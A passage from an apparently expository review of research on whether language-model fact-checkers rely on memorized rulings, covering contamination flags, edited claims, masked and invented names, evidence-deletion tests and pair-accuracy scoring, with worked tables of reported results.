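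The semantic measures handle rewording better but may still miss contradictions. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) notes that similarity between embeddings mainly reflects topic and can ignore negation. "The BBC pays for licences from the age of 75" and "The BBC does not pay for licences from the age of 75" may therefore count as close matches. A model that invents a plausible article on the right subject can get a high score with false evidence.

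On the new claims, the average semantic scores were already between 53% and 60%. A baseline would help to interpret them. Comparing each real article with a model's article on a different claim about the same topic would have shown how much of the score comes from the topic alone.

### Accuracy on the flagged claims

To see whether the flags matter for test scores, the researchers ran all six models in DEFAME, a fact-checking system that lets a model search the web for text and images over several rounds. They compared each model's accuracy on flagged claims, which had passed all three thresholds, with its accuracy on the rest. Every model was less accurate on the unflagged claims, with gaps ranging from 5.0 points for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 10.9 for Qwen3.5. The difference was statistically significant for all models except GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2.

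The researchers also counted how often two of the models switched to a different aspect of the topic while searching. Qwen3.5 did so 0.89 times per flagged claim and 1.24 times per unflagged claim, and Gemini 3.0 Pro did so 1.22 and 1.54 times. The researchers conclude that stored knowledge lets a model find the right evidence without exploring alternatives, and that this inflates accuracy.

This is plausible, since a model that remembers the walrus in Scarborough can search for it by name. But the flagged claims may just be easier to check, and so may the claims that Yoon and colleagues matched. A claim that one well-documented fact can settle takes fewer searches, whether or not the model already knew the fact.

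The formula may select such claims. A model needs only one good match to score high on a claim with one real evidence item, but several on a claim with five. In the AVeriTeC competition, the average evidence score across systems was 0.31 for claims with one reference item, 0.26 for those with two and 0.20 for those with three or more. If the same holds for articles written from memory, the flagged group will contain more claims that the fact-checker settled with little evidence.

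To check whether the two groups of claims were comparable, the researchers turned the claims into vectors and found an average similarity of 88.2% within the flagged group, 89.9% within the unflagged group and 87.9% between the two. This suggests that the groups have similar topics and styles, but it does not show that they are equally difficult.

The existing data would allow a better test, because the flagged claims differ from model to model. The test would measure GPT-5.2's accuracy on claims flagged for Gemini 3.0 Pro but not for GPT-5.2. If it gets 60% of these right but only 52% of the claims flagged for neither model, flagged claims are probably easier in themselves. If it gets about 52% of both, its own stored knowledge better explains its advantage on claims flagged for GPT-5.2. The flags would have to be fairly accurate, since an unflagged claim that GPT-5.2 got right from stored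 knowledge would look like an easy claim.

### From the gap to the overall score

The paper describes the differences between the groups as inflation of up to 11.34 points in macro-F1, the figure for Gemini 3.0 Flash. But a benchmark's published score covers all the claims, most of which are unflagged. Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, therefore use a different quantity, the estimated performance gain, which is the score on the whole test minus the score on the clean part. For accuracy, if p is the flagged share,

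estimated gain = p × (accuracy on flagged claims − accuracy on unflagged claims).

GPT-5.2 was right on 94 of its 154 flagged claims (61.0%) and 395 of the other 747 (52.9%), a gap of 8.2 points when calculated from the unrounded figures. Its accuracy on all 901 claims was 54.3%, so removing the flagged ones lowers its score by only 1.4 points. The last column of this table shows the same calculation for the other models.

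| Model | Flagged share | Accuracy, flagged | Accuracy, unflagged | Gap in points | Estimated gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 17.1% | 61.0% | 52.9% | 8.2 | 1.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 23.0% | 65.2% | 55.6% | 9.6 | 2.2 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 22.9% | 71.4% | 60.9% | 10.5 | 2.4 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 20.1% | 74.6% | 66.8% | 7.8 | 1.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 20.3% | 57.9% | 52.9% | 5.0 | 1.0 |
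| Qwen3.5-122B | 29.3% | 74.6% | 63.7% | 10.9 | 3.2 |

Singh and colleagues stress that this kind of estimate is only correlational. If flagged claims are easier anyway, part of the 1.4 points does not come from memory. But the estimate could also be too low, because the unflagged group includes every claim that passed only one or two thresholds. With GPT-5.2, 38.6% of the claims passed the threshold for Google's embedding model, more than twice the share that passed all three. If memory helped GPT-5.2 on some of those claims, its accuracy on the unflagged group is inflated too.

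Even when a large share of a test is flagged as overlapping with the training data, the overlap may raise the score very little. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on its Llama 3 models, estimates that 52% of Natural Questions, a widely used set of factual questions, was contaminated in this way, with virtually no effect on the score. In *Olmo 3* (2025), the developers removed test material from part of the training and measured the effect directly. Scores fell substantially on some tests and hardly at all on others. The cause of the drops is still somewhat uncertain, because the removal may also have taken away useful practice on similar questions.

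The changes in ranking are smaller than they first appear. Gemini 3.0 Flash had the highest macro-F1 on flagged claims (61.2), and GPT-5.2 had the highest on unflagged claims (52.8). However, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3.0 Pro were within about 0.3 points of GPT-5.2 on unflagged claims, and each model was scored on a different set of those claims. The accuracy ranking is almost the same on all 901 claims as on the unflagged ones. Only GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 change places, and they are less than half a point apart in both cases.

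### The claims that no model's article matched

The final comparison used only the claims that fell below all three thresholds for all six models, so every model answered the same claims. Of the 901 claims, 154 qualified (by coincidence, also the number flagged for GPT-5.2). DeepSeek-V3.2 had the highest macro-F1, at 55.9, and Gemini 3.0 Flash had the highest accuracy, at 63.64%.

Fact-checkers had refuted 105 of these claims, or 68.18%, so a program that always answered "refuted" would be more accurate than every model. Its macro-F1 would be only about 27, though, while all six models scored at least 39.1.

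They take the low scores to mean that models could still improve a lot on new claims. But a claim could pass this filter because its fact-check needed many pieces of evidence or an unusual argument, which would make it hard for any checker. DeepSeek-V3.2 did better here than on its own unflagged claims (55.2% accuracy compared with 52.9%). The difference is well within sampling error for a set this small, but it doesn't support the idea that stricter filtering removes more inflation.

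The researchers suggest balancing the labels in future benchmarks by correcting false claims, as VERITAS does. Rothermel and colleagues argue that such corrected claims are realistic because they are based on real fact-checking articles and their evidence. But the correction may be the same old fact that refuted the claim. The story about Barron Trump could become "Barron Trump will be too young to serve in the Senate in 2028", which a model can confirm without knowing anything about November 2025.

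### Testing only facts that have changed

Another approach starts from facts instead of claims. In *AntiLeakBench*, Wu, Pan and colleagues (2024) pointed out that newly collected test questions may still concern old knowledge, so they built questions only about facts that had changed after a model's cutoff. Their software searches Wikidata, a public database of facts with start and end dates, for entries with a new value, such as Lionel Messi's team changing from Paris Saint-Germain to Inter Miami. The software then looks for a version of a Wikipedia article from after the change that mentions both Messi and the new team, and the model receives it with the question.

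In the multiple-choice version, the old team is one of the options. A model that answers from memory will tend to choose it and get the question wrong. The 12 models Wu and colleagues tested commonly did worse on facts from after their cutoffs. Wu and colleagues slightly overstate the guarantee that a model can't know the answer, since a club can announce a transfer weeks before it takes effect, and the announcement may be in the training data.

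The method would be difficult to apply to most claims that reach fact-checkers. It works for a claim about which team Messi plays for, because Wikidata has an old value and a new one. But the false claim that Barron Trump announced a run for the Senate doesn't correspond to any change in Wikidata.

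## Changing the claim to see whether the verdict follows

Few claims concern facts that change as clearly as which team Messi plays for, but a tester can create a similar situation by editing an old claim so that its published ruling no longer fits. A model that repeats the ruling will then be wrong, while one that works from facts or evidence can still be right.

### Four edits to one claim

Suppose fact-checkers have rated this claim True: "The American unemployment rate was 3.5% in February 2020, as low as at any time in the previous 50 years." A tester can edit it in four ways. A paraphrase keeps the meaning, so the verdict should stay the same. A counterfactual edit changes a number, date or name so that the verdict should flip. Masking replaces names and dates with placeholders, so the model has less to recall. The fourth edit replaces a real name with an invented one. The model then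 has nothing to recall, so without evidence it should decline to give a verdict.

| Edit | Edited claim | Correct verdict, without documents | Verdict of a model that repeats the old ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | In February 2020, 3.5% of the American labour force was out of work, and the rate had not been lower for 50 years. | True | True |
| Changed number | The American unemployment rate was 6% in February 2020, as low as at any time in the previous 50 years. | False | True |
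| Masked names | The [COUNTRY] unemployment rate was 3.5% in [DATE], as low as at any time in the previous 50 years. | Cannot tell | Cannot tell, or a guess |
| Invented name | The Velmorian unemployment rate was 3.5% in February 2020, as low as at any time in the previous 50 years. | Cannot tell | True, if the rest reminds it of the original |

Changing the number is the most direct test for a memorized verdict because it makes the old ruling wrong. But a model that remembers the correct figure of 3.5% passes as easily as one that looks it up. To tell whether a model is recalling facts or verifying the claim, a tester has to edit the evidence instead.

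### Rewording without changing the meaning

Paraphrasing can easily change a claim's meaning by accident. *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026), a study of reworded scientific claims, has its annotators ask whether any possible evidence could support one version but not the other. By this test, "the lowest rate in 50 years" is not a paraphrase of "as low as at any time in the previous 50 years", because an equally low rate in 2019 would refute only the first.

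Under the same guidelines, "arguably outperforms" is equivalent to "consistently outperforms". This is debatable, since mixed results seem to support only the weaker wording. For political claims, such softening can determine the ruling. For example, the Facebook post about McDonald's fries is false because of the word "all".

Even a faithful paraphrase can lower a model's accuracy for reasons other than memory. *WinoWhat* (Gevers, De Marez et al., 2025) reworded a test in which a model chooses which of two options fits a gap in a sentence. Every model did worse, with Llama 2 70B falling from 78% to 70%. The researchers looked for the test items in training data and compared a set the models had been trained on with one they probably had not, and found that memorization had very little effect. Part of the drop may come from the scoring, because the new sentences put the gap at the end and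 the model's preference had to be calculated differently.

Reddy and Karmakar interpret a similar drop as a sign that models rely on familiar wording. They had GPT-4o rewrite 100 MMLU exam questions, once as paraphrases and once with the names of people and things replaced by descriptions. Average accuracy over six models fell from 61.5% to 56.4% on the paraphrases and 54.5% on the descriptions. But Llama 3.3 70B lost 13.6 points on the paraphrases, while GPT-4o, which had written them, gained 8.9. With only 100 questions, each accuracy has a margin of error of about ten points either way.

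A drop in accuracy after rewording is therefore weak evidence that a model relies on memory. An unchanged verdict is also weak evidence that it checks claims, because a model can match a reworded claim to an old hoax in its training data.

### Opposed claims before chatbots

Testers wrote claims in opposed pairs before anyone used chatbots as fact-checkers. In the 2019 test by Schuster and colleagues, each claim appears once with supporting evidence and once with refuting evidence. One claim says that Tim Roth is an English actor, and its partner says that he is an American actor. Each has a biographical sentence that supports it. When the first claim appears with the invented sentence that calls him American, the correct verdict is "refuted", whatever a model knows about Roth. Two people relabelled 285 of the 956 pairs and agreed with the intended labels in 94% of cases, so even short, handwritten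 edits left some labels open to dispute.

Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay (2021), in *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence*, collected such pairs on a much larger scale from Wikipedia. Its editors constantly correct and update sentences, and each factual change leaves an earlier and a later version. One article first gave worldwide sales of the Toyota Prius as 4.7 million and later as 5.264 million. Annotators wrote two opposing claims, that the Prius had sold more than 5 million and that it had sold fewer. Each version of the sentence supports one claim and refutes the other.

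The annotators reviewed 304,671 revised sentences and found that only 35% contained a factual change. With invented revisions added, the dataset, VitaminC, has more than 400,000 pairs of claims and evidence. When the evidence switched between supporting and refuting a claim, a model trained on FEVER changed its verdict only 56% of the time. After training on VitaminC as well, it did so 86% of the time.

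Neither dataset consists of claims that fact-checkers have ruled on, so neither tests whether a model remembers a ruling. They do show that a model can score well on ordinary claims while being largely insensitive to a difference that decides the verdict, and that training can partly correct this.

### New numbers in fact-checked claims

In *NumPert*, Aarnes and Setty (2025) edited claims from QuanTemp, a collection of fact-checked claims that contain numbers. They gave each model the claim and its evidence, without the summary of the verdict. Some edits kept the claim true, for example by writing "12" as "twelve". Others made a true claim false by changing the number. The researchers checked the edited claims by hand.

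GPT-4o mini correctly accepted 85% of the unedited true claims, but rejected only 57% of the versions with a different number written out in words. GPT-5 accepted fewer of the originals (76%) but rejected more of these edited versions (86%).

In a second study, *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification*, Aarnes and Setty (2026) also fine-tuned small models, training them further on labelled examples. The table shows how often four models gave the correct verdict on true claims and on edited versions that the researchers labelled false.

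| Model | Unedited true claims | Different number, in words | Random number | Number hidden by "#" signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 78.1% | 86.1% | 90.1% | 17.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 86.4% | 69.6% | 87.0% | 8.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned on unedited claims | 95.8% | 7.4% | 12.5% | 5.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned on edited claims too | 93.2% | 96.3% | 99.5% | 100.0% |

The model in the third row accepts nearly every true claim and still accepts it after the number has changed, almost exactly as a model that repeats old rulings would. Memorized rulings are an unlikely explanation, however, because the same model rejected most of the wrong numbers before fine-tuning, and the fine-tuning used different claims from the test. The model more likely learned to judge by something the edit leaves unchanged, such as the tone of the evidence, which may still reveal what the fact-checker thought of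 the original claim. An unchanged verdict therefore shows that the model ignored the edit, but not why.

The last column is hard to interpret. A claim that unemployment was "###%" can't be judged true or false, but the models had to choose one or the other. In the earlier study, models often treated the # signs as a blank and filled it in from the evidence. A version of Qwen3-8B trained on every kind of edit except this one rejected only 13% of the claims with hidden numbers, so the perfect score in the last row probably comes from learning that "#" means "false".

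### Why the pair needs a single score

GPT-5.4 Pro did better on claims with a random wrong number than on the true originals. It may be good at spotting wrong numbers, or it may tend to label claims false whether or not they are. Separate scores for originals and edits don't show which explanation is right, and averaging the two can hide the gap completely.

Take 100 true claims and make a false version of each. The table compares four invented models.

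| Model | Originals right | Edited versions right | Accuracy over all 200 | Pairs with both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the old label | 100 | 0 | 50% | 0 |
| Always answers "false" | 0 | 100 | 50% | 0 |
| Tosses a coin | 50 | 50 | 50% | about 25 |
| Usually follows the facts | 85 | 80 | 82.5% | 70 |

The first model would get a perfect score on the originals alone, but its pair accuracy is zero because a pair counts only if both verdicts are right. Pair accuracy is also zero for the model that always outputs "false", which would get a perfect score on the edited versions alone.

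The two separate scores give only a range for pair accuracy. If a model gets a share a of the originals and a share b of the edited versions right, its pair accuracy is at least a + b − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of a and b. GPT-4o mini scored 85% and 57%, so its pair accuracy is between 42% and 57%, assuming it also got 85% of the originals behind those particular edits right.

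Aarnes and Setty tested models on 5,227 VitaminC pairs, in which the claim stays the same and a number in the evidence changes. Qwen3-8B without fine-tuning was right on 91.0% of the individual items in their VitaminC test and on 84.3% of the pairs. The version trained on edited claims, which rejected nearly all of those claims, scored 78.4% and 54.5%. For example, it accepted the claim that a film "grossed more than $25 million" on evidence of $24.9 million. Aarnes and Setty conclude that it had learned to check whether two numbers are roughly equal, which was enough for the edited claims but not for claims that say "more than".

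So a model can learn to handle one kind of edit without becoming a better checker in general. The researchers do have evidence that the model learned more than how to recognise edited text. Fine-tuning on edited claims raised accuracy by 7.5 points when the new number was within 10% of the old one, but by only 2.9 points when it differed by more than 100%. A model that only recognised edited text should have gained at least as much on the most conspicuous changes. However, the model presumably started with more room to improve on small changes, which could also explain the difference.

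### Masked names in 2,554 claims

Changing a number in a claim requires a new label. Software can do the masking, so Lu and Setiawan could mask 2,554 AVeriTeC claims. Qwen3-14B had to answer "true" or "false" without evidence. After masking, it recognised far fewer of the true claims, but its accuracy fell only slightly because 68% of the claims were false and its recall on those rose from 0.846 to 0.937.

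A masked claim is harder to judge even for someone with no memory of the events, so the fall could come from lost information. To estimate that effect, the researchers used GPT-2-XL as a control. Its training text ends in December 2017, before 97.5% of the claims, so it cannot include the outcomes of those claims. They also repeated the test with phi-4, a Microsoft model that, like Qwen3-14B, was trained on text from after the events.

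| Model | Recall on true claims, names shown | Names masked | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.421 | 0.131 | 0.290 |
| phi-4 | 0.277 | 0.039 | 0.238 |
| GPT-2-XL | 0.394 | 0.686 | −0.292 |

GPT-2-XL moved the other way and called more claims true after masking. The difference-in-differences is the fall for Qwen3-14B minus the fall for the control,

0.290 − (−0.292) = 0.582.

Lu and Setiawan argue that if lost information had caused the fall, the control should have shown one too. They conclude that most of Qwen3-14B's fall comes from remembered outcomes.

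Masking might also push each model towards the answer it tends to give, which is "false" for Qwen3-14B and "true" for GPT-2-XL. Such a push should affect true and false claims equally. A test of this compared how much masking lowered the probability each model gave to "true" on the two kinds of claim. For Qwen3-14B, it fell by 0.279 on true claims and 0.089 on false ones, a difference of 0.190. For GPT-2-XL, the difference was only 0.009.

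### How much of the fall is memory

The memory effect cannot be as large as 0.582. Memories tied to names should not help once the names are masked, so Qwen3-14B's recall on masked claims would be about 0.131 with or without such memories. If masking otherwise raised its recall by 0.292, as it did for GPT-2-XL, its recall with names but without memory would be 0.131 − 0.292 = −0.161, which is impossible. The two models evidently respond differently to placeholders, and half of the 0.582 is the rise in recall of GPT-2-XL, the control.

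GPT-2-XL is also a weak control. It has about 1.5 billion parameters, roughly a ninth as many as Qwen3-14B, and had no training in following instructions. With names shown, it labeled 39% of the true claims true, but its overall accuracy implies that it also labeled about 29% of the false ones true. It could hardly tell the two apart, so masking could not reduce that ability much. Its training data also did not contain the word "COVID-19", so masking that word removed much less information for GPT-2-XL than for a model trained on text that uses it.

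The check by label is better evidence, but the two groups of claims started from different levels. Before masking, Qwen3-14B called 42.1% of the true claims and 15.4% of the false ones true, so the share could drop much more for the true claims. If masking made the model withdraw 65% of its "true" verdicts regardless of the label, the shares would fall by 27 and 10 points. The actual falls were 29 and 9 points. A general shift toward "false" can therefore produce most of the asymmetry.

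The check does show that names helped Qwen3-14B distinguish true claims from false ones. Without them, it labeled 13% of the true claims and 6% of the false ones as true, so most of the difference disappeared. Memory of the outcomes is a likely reason, but names also let the model use knowledge of a person's job or a country's laws, which can help settle a claim.

Masking can also turn a claim into nonsense or make it impossible to verify. One of the researchers' examples is the true claim that Russia had developed a vaccine against COVID-19. Their software mistook the disease for a person, so the masked version reads that some place has developed a vaccine to fight "[PERSON_1]". Qwen3-14B's probability for "true" fell from 1.00 to 0.00, but a model could reject that sentence as nonsense even if it hadn't relied on memory to judge the original. Another example is a claim about Kanye West's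 run for president in 2020, which nobody could verify with his name, the country and the year masked. "Cannot tell" would be the right answer, but the model had to choose "true" or "false", and "false" was the sensible guess because most claims in the set are false.

The experiment suggests that Qwen3-14B relied on what Lu and Setiawan call remembered outcomes, but it doesn't show whether the model had learned any fact-checkers' rulings. Someone who followed the news in 2020 but never read a fact-check would also recognise the claim about West and fail on the masked version.

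The test would be easier to interpret if the model could answer "cannot tell" and if the tester replaced names with descriptions, as Reddy and Karmakar did. "The rapper who released *The College Dropout*" still identifies West, so the claim remains checkable, but the model has to work out who it is about.

### Models whose training text ends on a fixed date

A better control would differ from the tested model only in the end date of its training text. Researchers in finance have begun to build suitable models, because a model trained on text that reports what happened to a share price can't give a fair test of a trading strategy. *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) introduces two series, ChronoBERT and ChronoGPT, in which each model is trained only on text available up to its date.

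Chatbots are also trained on example instructions and answers, which can introduce later knowledge. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) therefore applies the date limit at this stage too. One of its models uses only text from 1999 or earlier in both stages. The paper acknowledges that the limit lowers performance and suggests comparing its models with ordinary ones of similar size, such as Llama 3.2 3B. This would avoid the large size gap between GPT-2-XL and Qwen3-14B.

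Two models from the same series would match even more closely. *DatedGPT* (2026) compares stock-market predictions from two such models, the newest in the series and one whose training data ends the year before the headlines. It also checks that the training data really ends when it should, using perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text. For a model with data up to 2020, perplexity began to rise steadily around that year.

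For the AVeriTeC claims from 2020, a tester could compare a model whose training text ends in 2019 with one whose training text ends in 2021. Both sets of text would cover Kanye West, but only the later one could include his 2020 run for president. If masking lowered recall by 12 points in the earlier model and 28 in the later one, the extra 16 points would be a reasonable estimate of what the text from 2020 and 2021 contributed. That estimate would still combine the effects of news and fact-checkers' rulings. Since the researchers choose the training text, they could help separate the two by training a third model on the later model's text without the fact-checks.

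The model's training data should end close to the date of the claims. *NoLBERT* (2025) describes a model trained only on text from 1976 to 1995, partly because word meanings change over time. Such a model would lack most of the background to a claim from 2020, so a comparison would not separate the effect of missing outcomes from the effect of missing vocabulary.

The main obstacle is cost. *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?* (2025) points out that each new end date requires carefully selecting text and training again. Researchers can afford this for small models, but small models may be too poor at judging claims for the comparison to be useful. If both models are guessing, masking will affect them about equally, regardless of what the later one was trained on.

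### Invented names with matching evidence

An invented name removes the real person or country from the claim but keeps the sentence readable. The correct answer then depends on whether the model has evidence. Without any, it should abstain on the claim about Velmoria, because no such country exists. If the tester supplies a statistical report that gives Velmoria's unemployment rate as 3.5%, and the rates for the previous 50 years, the model should accept the claim.

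*Identifying Legal Holdings with LLMs* (2025) uses this edit on court opinions, with invented case names in place of real ones. The passage still contains what the model needs to identify the legal point, so the right answer does not change. Xu and colleagues do the same in LiveFact, their monthly benchmark of news claims, and replace names in the claim, the background text and the evidence. They call the share of verdicts that change the overturn rate, and combine it with the loss in accuracy:

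SSA factor = (accuracy on originals − accuracy on renamed versions) × overturn rate × 100.

If accuracy falls from 72% to 66% and 15% of the verdicts change, the factor is 0.06 × 0.15 × 100 = 0.9. A high value is supposed to indicate that the model relies on what it knows about particular names.

The factor can miss reliance on names. If renaming turns 15% of the verdicts from right to wrong and another 15% from wrong to right, accuracy stays the same and the factor is zero, even though 30% of the verdicts changed. Some verdicts may also change by chance, because a chatbot doesn't always give the same answer twice. Running the unedited claims a second time would show how many.

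Invented names can also make the background text contradict real-world facts. In LiveFact's example, "Trump" becomes "Wannetta". If the text then says that Wannetta is the president of the United States, a model may reject a claim because the text conflicts with its training data, and the tester will count the rejection as a sign of contamination.

### Edited claims need rulings of their own

No fact-checker has ruled on an edited claim, so the tester has to label it. This is easiest when the edit makes a true claim false. In *NumPert*, Aarnes and Setty did not try to make false claims true, because a claim can be false for several reasons and correcting one number may leave other errors. Changing "all" to "some" makes the post about McDonald's fries true, but no small edit will make a fabricated quotation genuine.

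To get enough true claims for VERITAS, Rothermel and colleagues had language models correct about 32,000 false or misleading ones. Language-model checks then removed 23.1% because they were no longer the kind of thing people would share, for instance because they were too specific. Another 9.9% were dropped because the labeling models disagreed too much.

*When Claims Evolve* (2025) tests whether search tools still find the right fact-check after a claim has been edited. Three human annotators checked whether the fact-check still applied to each edited claim, whether the main claim was the same, and whether a social media user might plausibly write it. An edit passed only if all three annotators agreed. The study also used a language model to check the edits. The annotators judged every edit the model approved to be valid, but the model approved only about half of the valid edits that added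 typing errors.

Plausibility matters because a model can reject an absurd claim without checking anything. One of Aarnes and Setty's edits puts a minus sign in front of a percentage, which can produce an impossible claim, such as an unemployment rate of −3.5%. Models often accepted such claims anyway because they treated the sign as a typo. A tester can check whether the edits themselves reveal which claims are false by showing a model the edited claims without evidence. If the model can identify the false ones about events it knows nothing about, the edits are detectable from the wording alone.

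A small change, by contrast, may not make a claim false. *NumPert* tried to make some claims false by raising their numbers by only 10% before writing them out in words. That would turn an unemployment rate of 3.5% into 3.85%, which PolitiFact might well rate Mostly True. One model called the difference between $330,000 in a claim and $300,000 in the evidence minor, and the test counted this as an error.

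The original label can be doubtful too. Aarnes and Setty's 2026 paper illustrates its method with a claim about American unemployment much like the one above, but in this one the rate "fell to 3.5%" in February 2020. The claim is labelled "true", but the evidence shows that the rate was unchanged from January. A strict checker would reject both the original and the version with 6%, and would fail the pair because it read the evidence carefully.

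## Changing the evidence to see whether the verdict follows

Editing the evidence instead of the claim can distinguish a model that recalls the right facts from one that looks them up. Suppose a model reads McDonald's supplier pages and calls the Facebook post about Bill Gates's potatoes false. The tester can remove the pages, or alter them so that they name Gates's farms as the only supplier. A model that relies on the pages should then answer that it lacks evidence in the first case and accept the post in the second, while one that relies on memory will still call the post false.

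Researchers have tried both changes, and they disagree about which response is the good one.

### Deleting the sentences that a model cites

In *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026) give a model a claim and a set of numbered sentences, and tell it to verify the claim "strictly against the provided evidence". The model returns a label (supported, refuted or not enough information) and the numbers of the sentences it relied on. The researchers then delete those sentences and ask about the same claim again. They do this four times, each time deleting whatever the model cited in the previous round.

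The researchers used only claims that the original evidence clearly supports or refutes. Once they removed that evidence, they expected the model to answer "not enough information", but Llama 3 8B often didn't. For example, it accepted the claim that Queen is a British rock band formed in London and cited a sentence that supports it. After they deleted that sentence, the model still accepted the claim and cited an unrelated sentence.

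The main score is immediate sensitivity. Let a₀ be the model's accuracy with all the sentences, and a₁ the share of claims that still get the original correct label after the first deletion. Then

immediate sensitivity = 1 − a₁ / a₀,

which the researchers multiply by 100. A model that always abstains after the deletion scores 100, and one that never changes its verdict scores 0. On FEVER, GPT-4o-mini had an accuracy of 87.24% and a sensitivity of 54.91, so a₁ = 87.24% × (1 − 0.5491) ≈ 39%. It kept giving the original label on about 39% of the claims after losing the sentences it had cited for it.

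The same calculation gives the two middle columns of this table for the other models. The last two rows show Llama 3.1 8B after further training on FEVER.

| Model | Accuracy with all sentences | Original label after one deletion | Original label after four | Immediate sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 87.2% | 39.3% | 19.0% | 54.91 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 80.8% | 20.1% | 1.3% | 75.15 |
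| Qwen2.5-32B | 83.2% | 27.5% | 3.8% | 66.95 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.1% | 46.7% | 26.7% | 43.79 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary fine-tuning | 96.2% | 85.8% | 85.6% | 10.75 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, paired training | 95.7% | 0.9% | under 0.1% | 99.06 |

The most accurate model in the table is also the least sensitive, so anyone who chose a fact-checking model by accuracy alone would pick one whose verdicts hardly change when the evidence is removed.

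### What the deletion leaves behind

A model may be right to keep its verdict, because the remaining sentences may still support it. FEVER's annotators recorded enough evidence to settle each claim, but not every sentence that could settle it, a limitation Deng and colleagues acknowledge.

A model can also cite the wrong sentence in the first round, so that the deletion removes nothing important. GPT-4o-mini cited only about 70% of the evidence sentences the annotators had marked, so the rest stayed in place for the next round. This can't fully explain its weaker reaction to the deletion, because Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite cited even fewer of them, about 67%, yet reacted more strongly.

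The later rounds are more informative because less evidence should remain each time. After four deletions, GPT-4o-mini still gave the original label on 19% of the claims in FEVER, which uses Wikipedia articles, but on less than 1% in SciFact, which uses research abstracts. Memory would explain the difference well, since a model probably knows more about rock bands than about the results of particular experiments. But abstracts are short, and a Wikipedia article may repeat the same fact in different words, so more evidence may remain.

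The low sensitivity after ordinary fine-tuning probably has another cause. The researchers left out claims with the label "not enough information", so in this training the model saw thousands of examples and never once saw abstention as the right answer. The results on SciFact support this explanation. Before fine-tuning, Llama 3.1 8B kept the original label on about 6% of the SciFact claims after four deletions. After fine-tuning on FEVER, it kept it on about 76%. Training on Wikipedia claims can hardly have taught the model that much about scientific research. It seems to have lost the habit of abstaining, and then to have chosen between "supported" and "refuted" using whatever it had, including leftover sentences, stored facts and the wording of the claim. (It also cited fewer of the marked sentences than before, so each deletion may have removed less.)

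FEVER's claims have no published rulings, so on that dataset the test can show only that a verdict does not depend on the cited sentences, not that the model memorized the verdict.

### Training a model to give up its verdict

Deng and colleagues then trained Llama 3.1 8B on pairs of examples. One example in each pair has the claim with all the sentences, and the model must return the correct label and its evidence. The other has the same claim without the evidence, and the model must return "not enough information". The training minimises

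loss = −log P(correct label and evidence | claim, all sentences) − log P(not enough information | claim, remaining sentences).

Each term is small when the model gives the desired answer a high probability. If the remaining sentences included unnoticed evidence, training on them would teach the model to ignore good evidence. The researchers therefore had three other language models search these sentences for evidence, and removed any sentence that at least two of them picked.

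Paired training raised sensitivity on FEVER to 99.06, with only slightly lower accuracy than ordinary fine-tuning (95.66% compared with 96.18%). Sensitivity was also high, at 92 to 96, on datasets that the researchers had not used in training. But on one of these, a set of claims about the climate called Climate-FEVER, accuracy was 74.9% after paired training, compared with 84.5% after ordinary fine-tuning. All of the claims in that set have a definite label, so a model that has learned to abstain readily will lose points on them.

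The researchers also recorded the model's hidden state, a long list of numbers, just before it answered in three situations: with the evidence, after each deletion, and with no documents and an instruction to use general knowledge. They measured whether the deletions moved the state in the direction of the general-knowledge state. In the untrained model, the deletions increasingly moved it in that direction on three of the four datasets, while in the model with paired training the direction of movement stayed about the same.

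This fits the idea that the untrained model falls back on memory. But a state recorded just before the answer also reflects the answer the model is about to give. The untrained model often gives a definite verdict both after a deletion and from general knowledge, whereas the trained model is about to abstain. Part of the similarity may therefore come from the answers being alike, however the model reached them.

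### Taking away all the evidence at once

Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, mostly avoid the problem of leftover sentences. They took 300 AVeriTeC claims and gave each model a packet of at least eight short passages. In one condition, the packet mixed the annotators' evidence for the claim with passages that annotators had written for other claims. In the other, it contained only passages for other claims. The claims come from published fact-checks, so a model may have learned the rulings. The models were also much newer than those Deng and colleagues used.

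| Model | Definite verdicts with the evidence | Definite verdicts without it | Of these, matching the reference label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 203 of 300 | 43 of 300 | 27 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 146 of 300 | 21 of 300 | 17 |

Both models mostly abstained when they should have. When they gave a definite verdict instead, it matched the reference label in 63% of cases for the 9B model and 81% for the 27B model, although these are percentages of very few claims. Definite verdicts given without regard to the claim would match about 35% of the time, because 35% of the claims in the sample were supported and 35% were refuted.

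Those correct verdicts may have come from memory, but some of the unrelated passages may have helped, since the researchers picked passages on similar topics. An unsupported verdict can also come from careless reading. For the claim that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals, one packet included a passage about a prank website called React 365, which shared only the number with the claim. Both models abstained when they judged the packet alone, but a system in which the 9B model played several roles quoted the passage and declared the claim refuted.

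The larger model also abstained far more often than the smaller one when it had the evidence, so it was right on only 156 claims, compared with 186 for the smaller model. One claim named two men who went to jail for throwing bacon at a mosque. The evidence described the attack and the sentence but didn't name the men, and the larger model answered that it didn't have enough information. A model that abstains often will look well grounded when the evidence is missing, so that result means little unless we also know how often the model abstains when it has the evidence.

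These figures are far below the 39% for GPT-4o-mini on FEVER, but they don't prove that newer models have stopped relying on memory. FEVER's claims are about subjects with Wikipedia pages, and Deng and colleagues left most of each document in place.

### Replacing true evidence with false evidence

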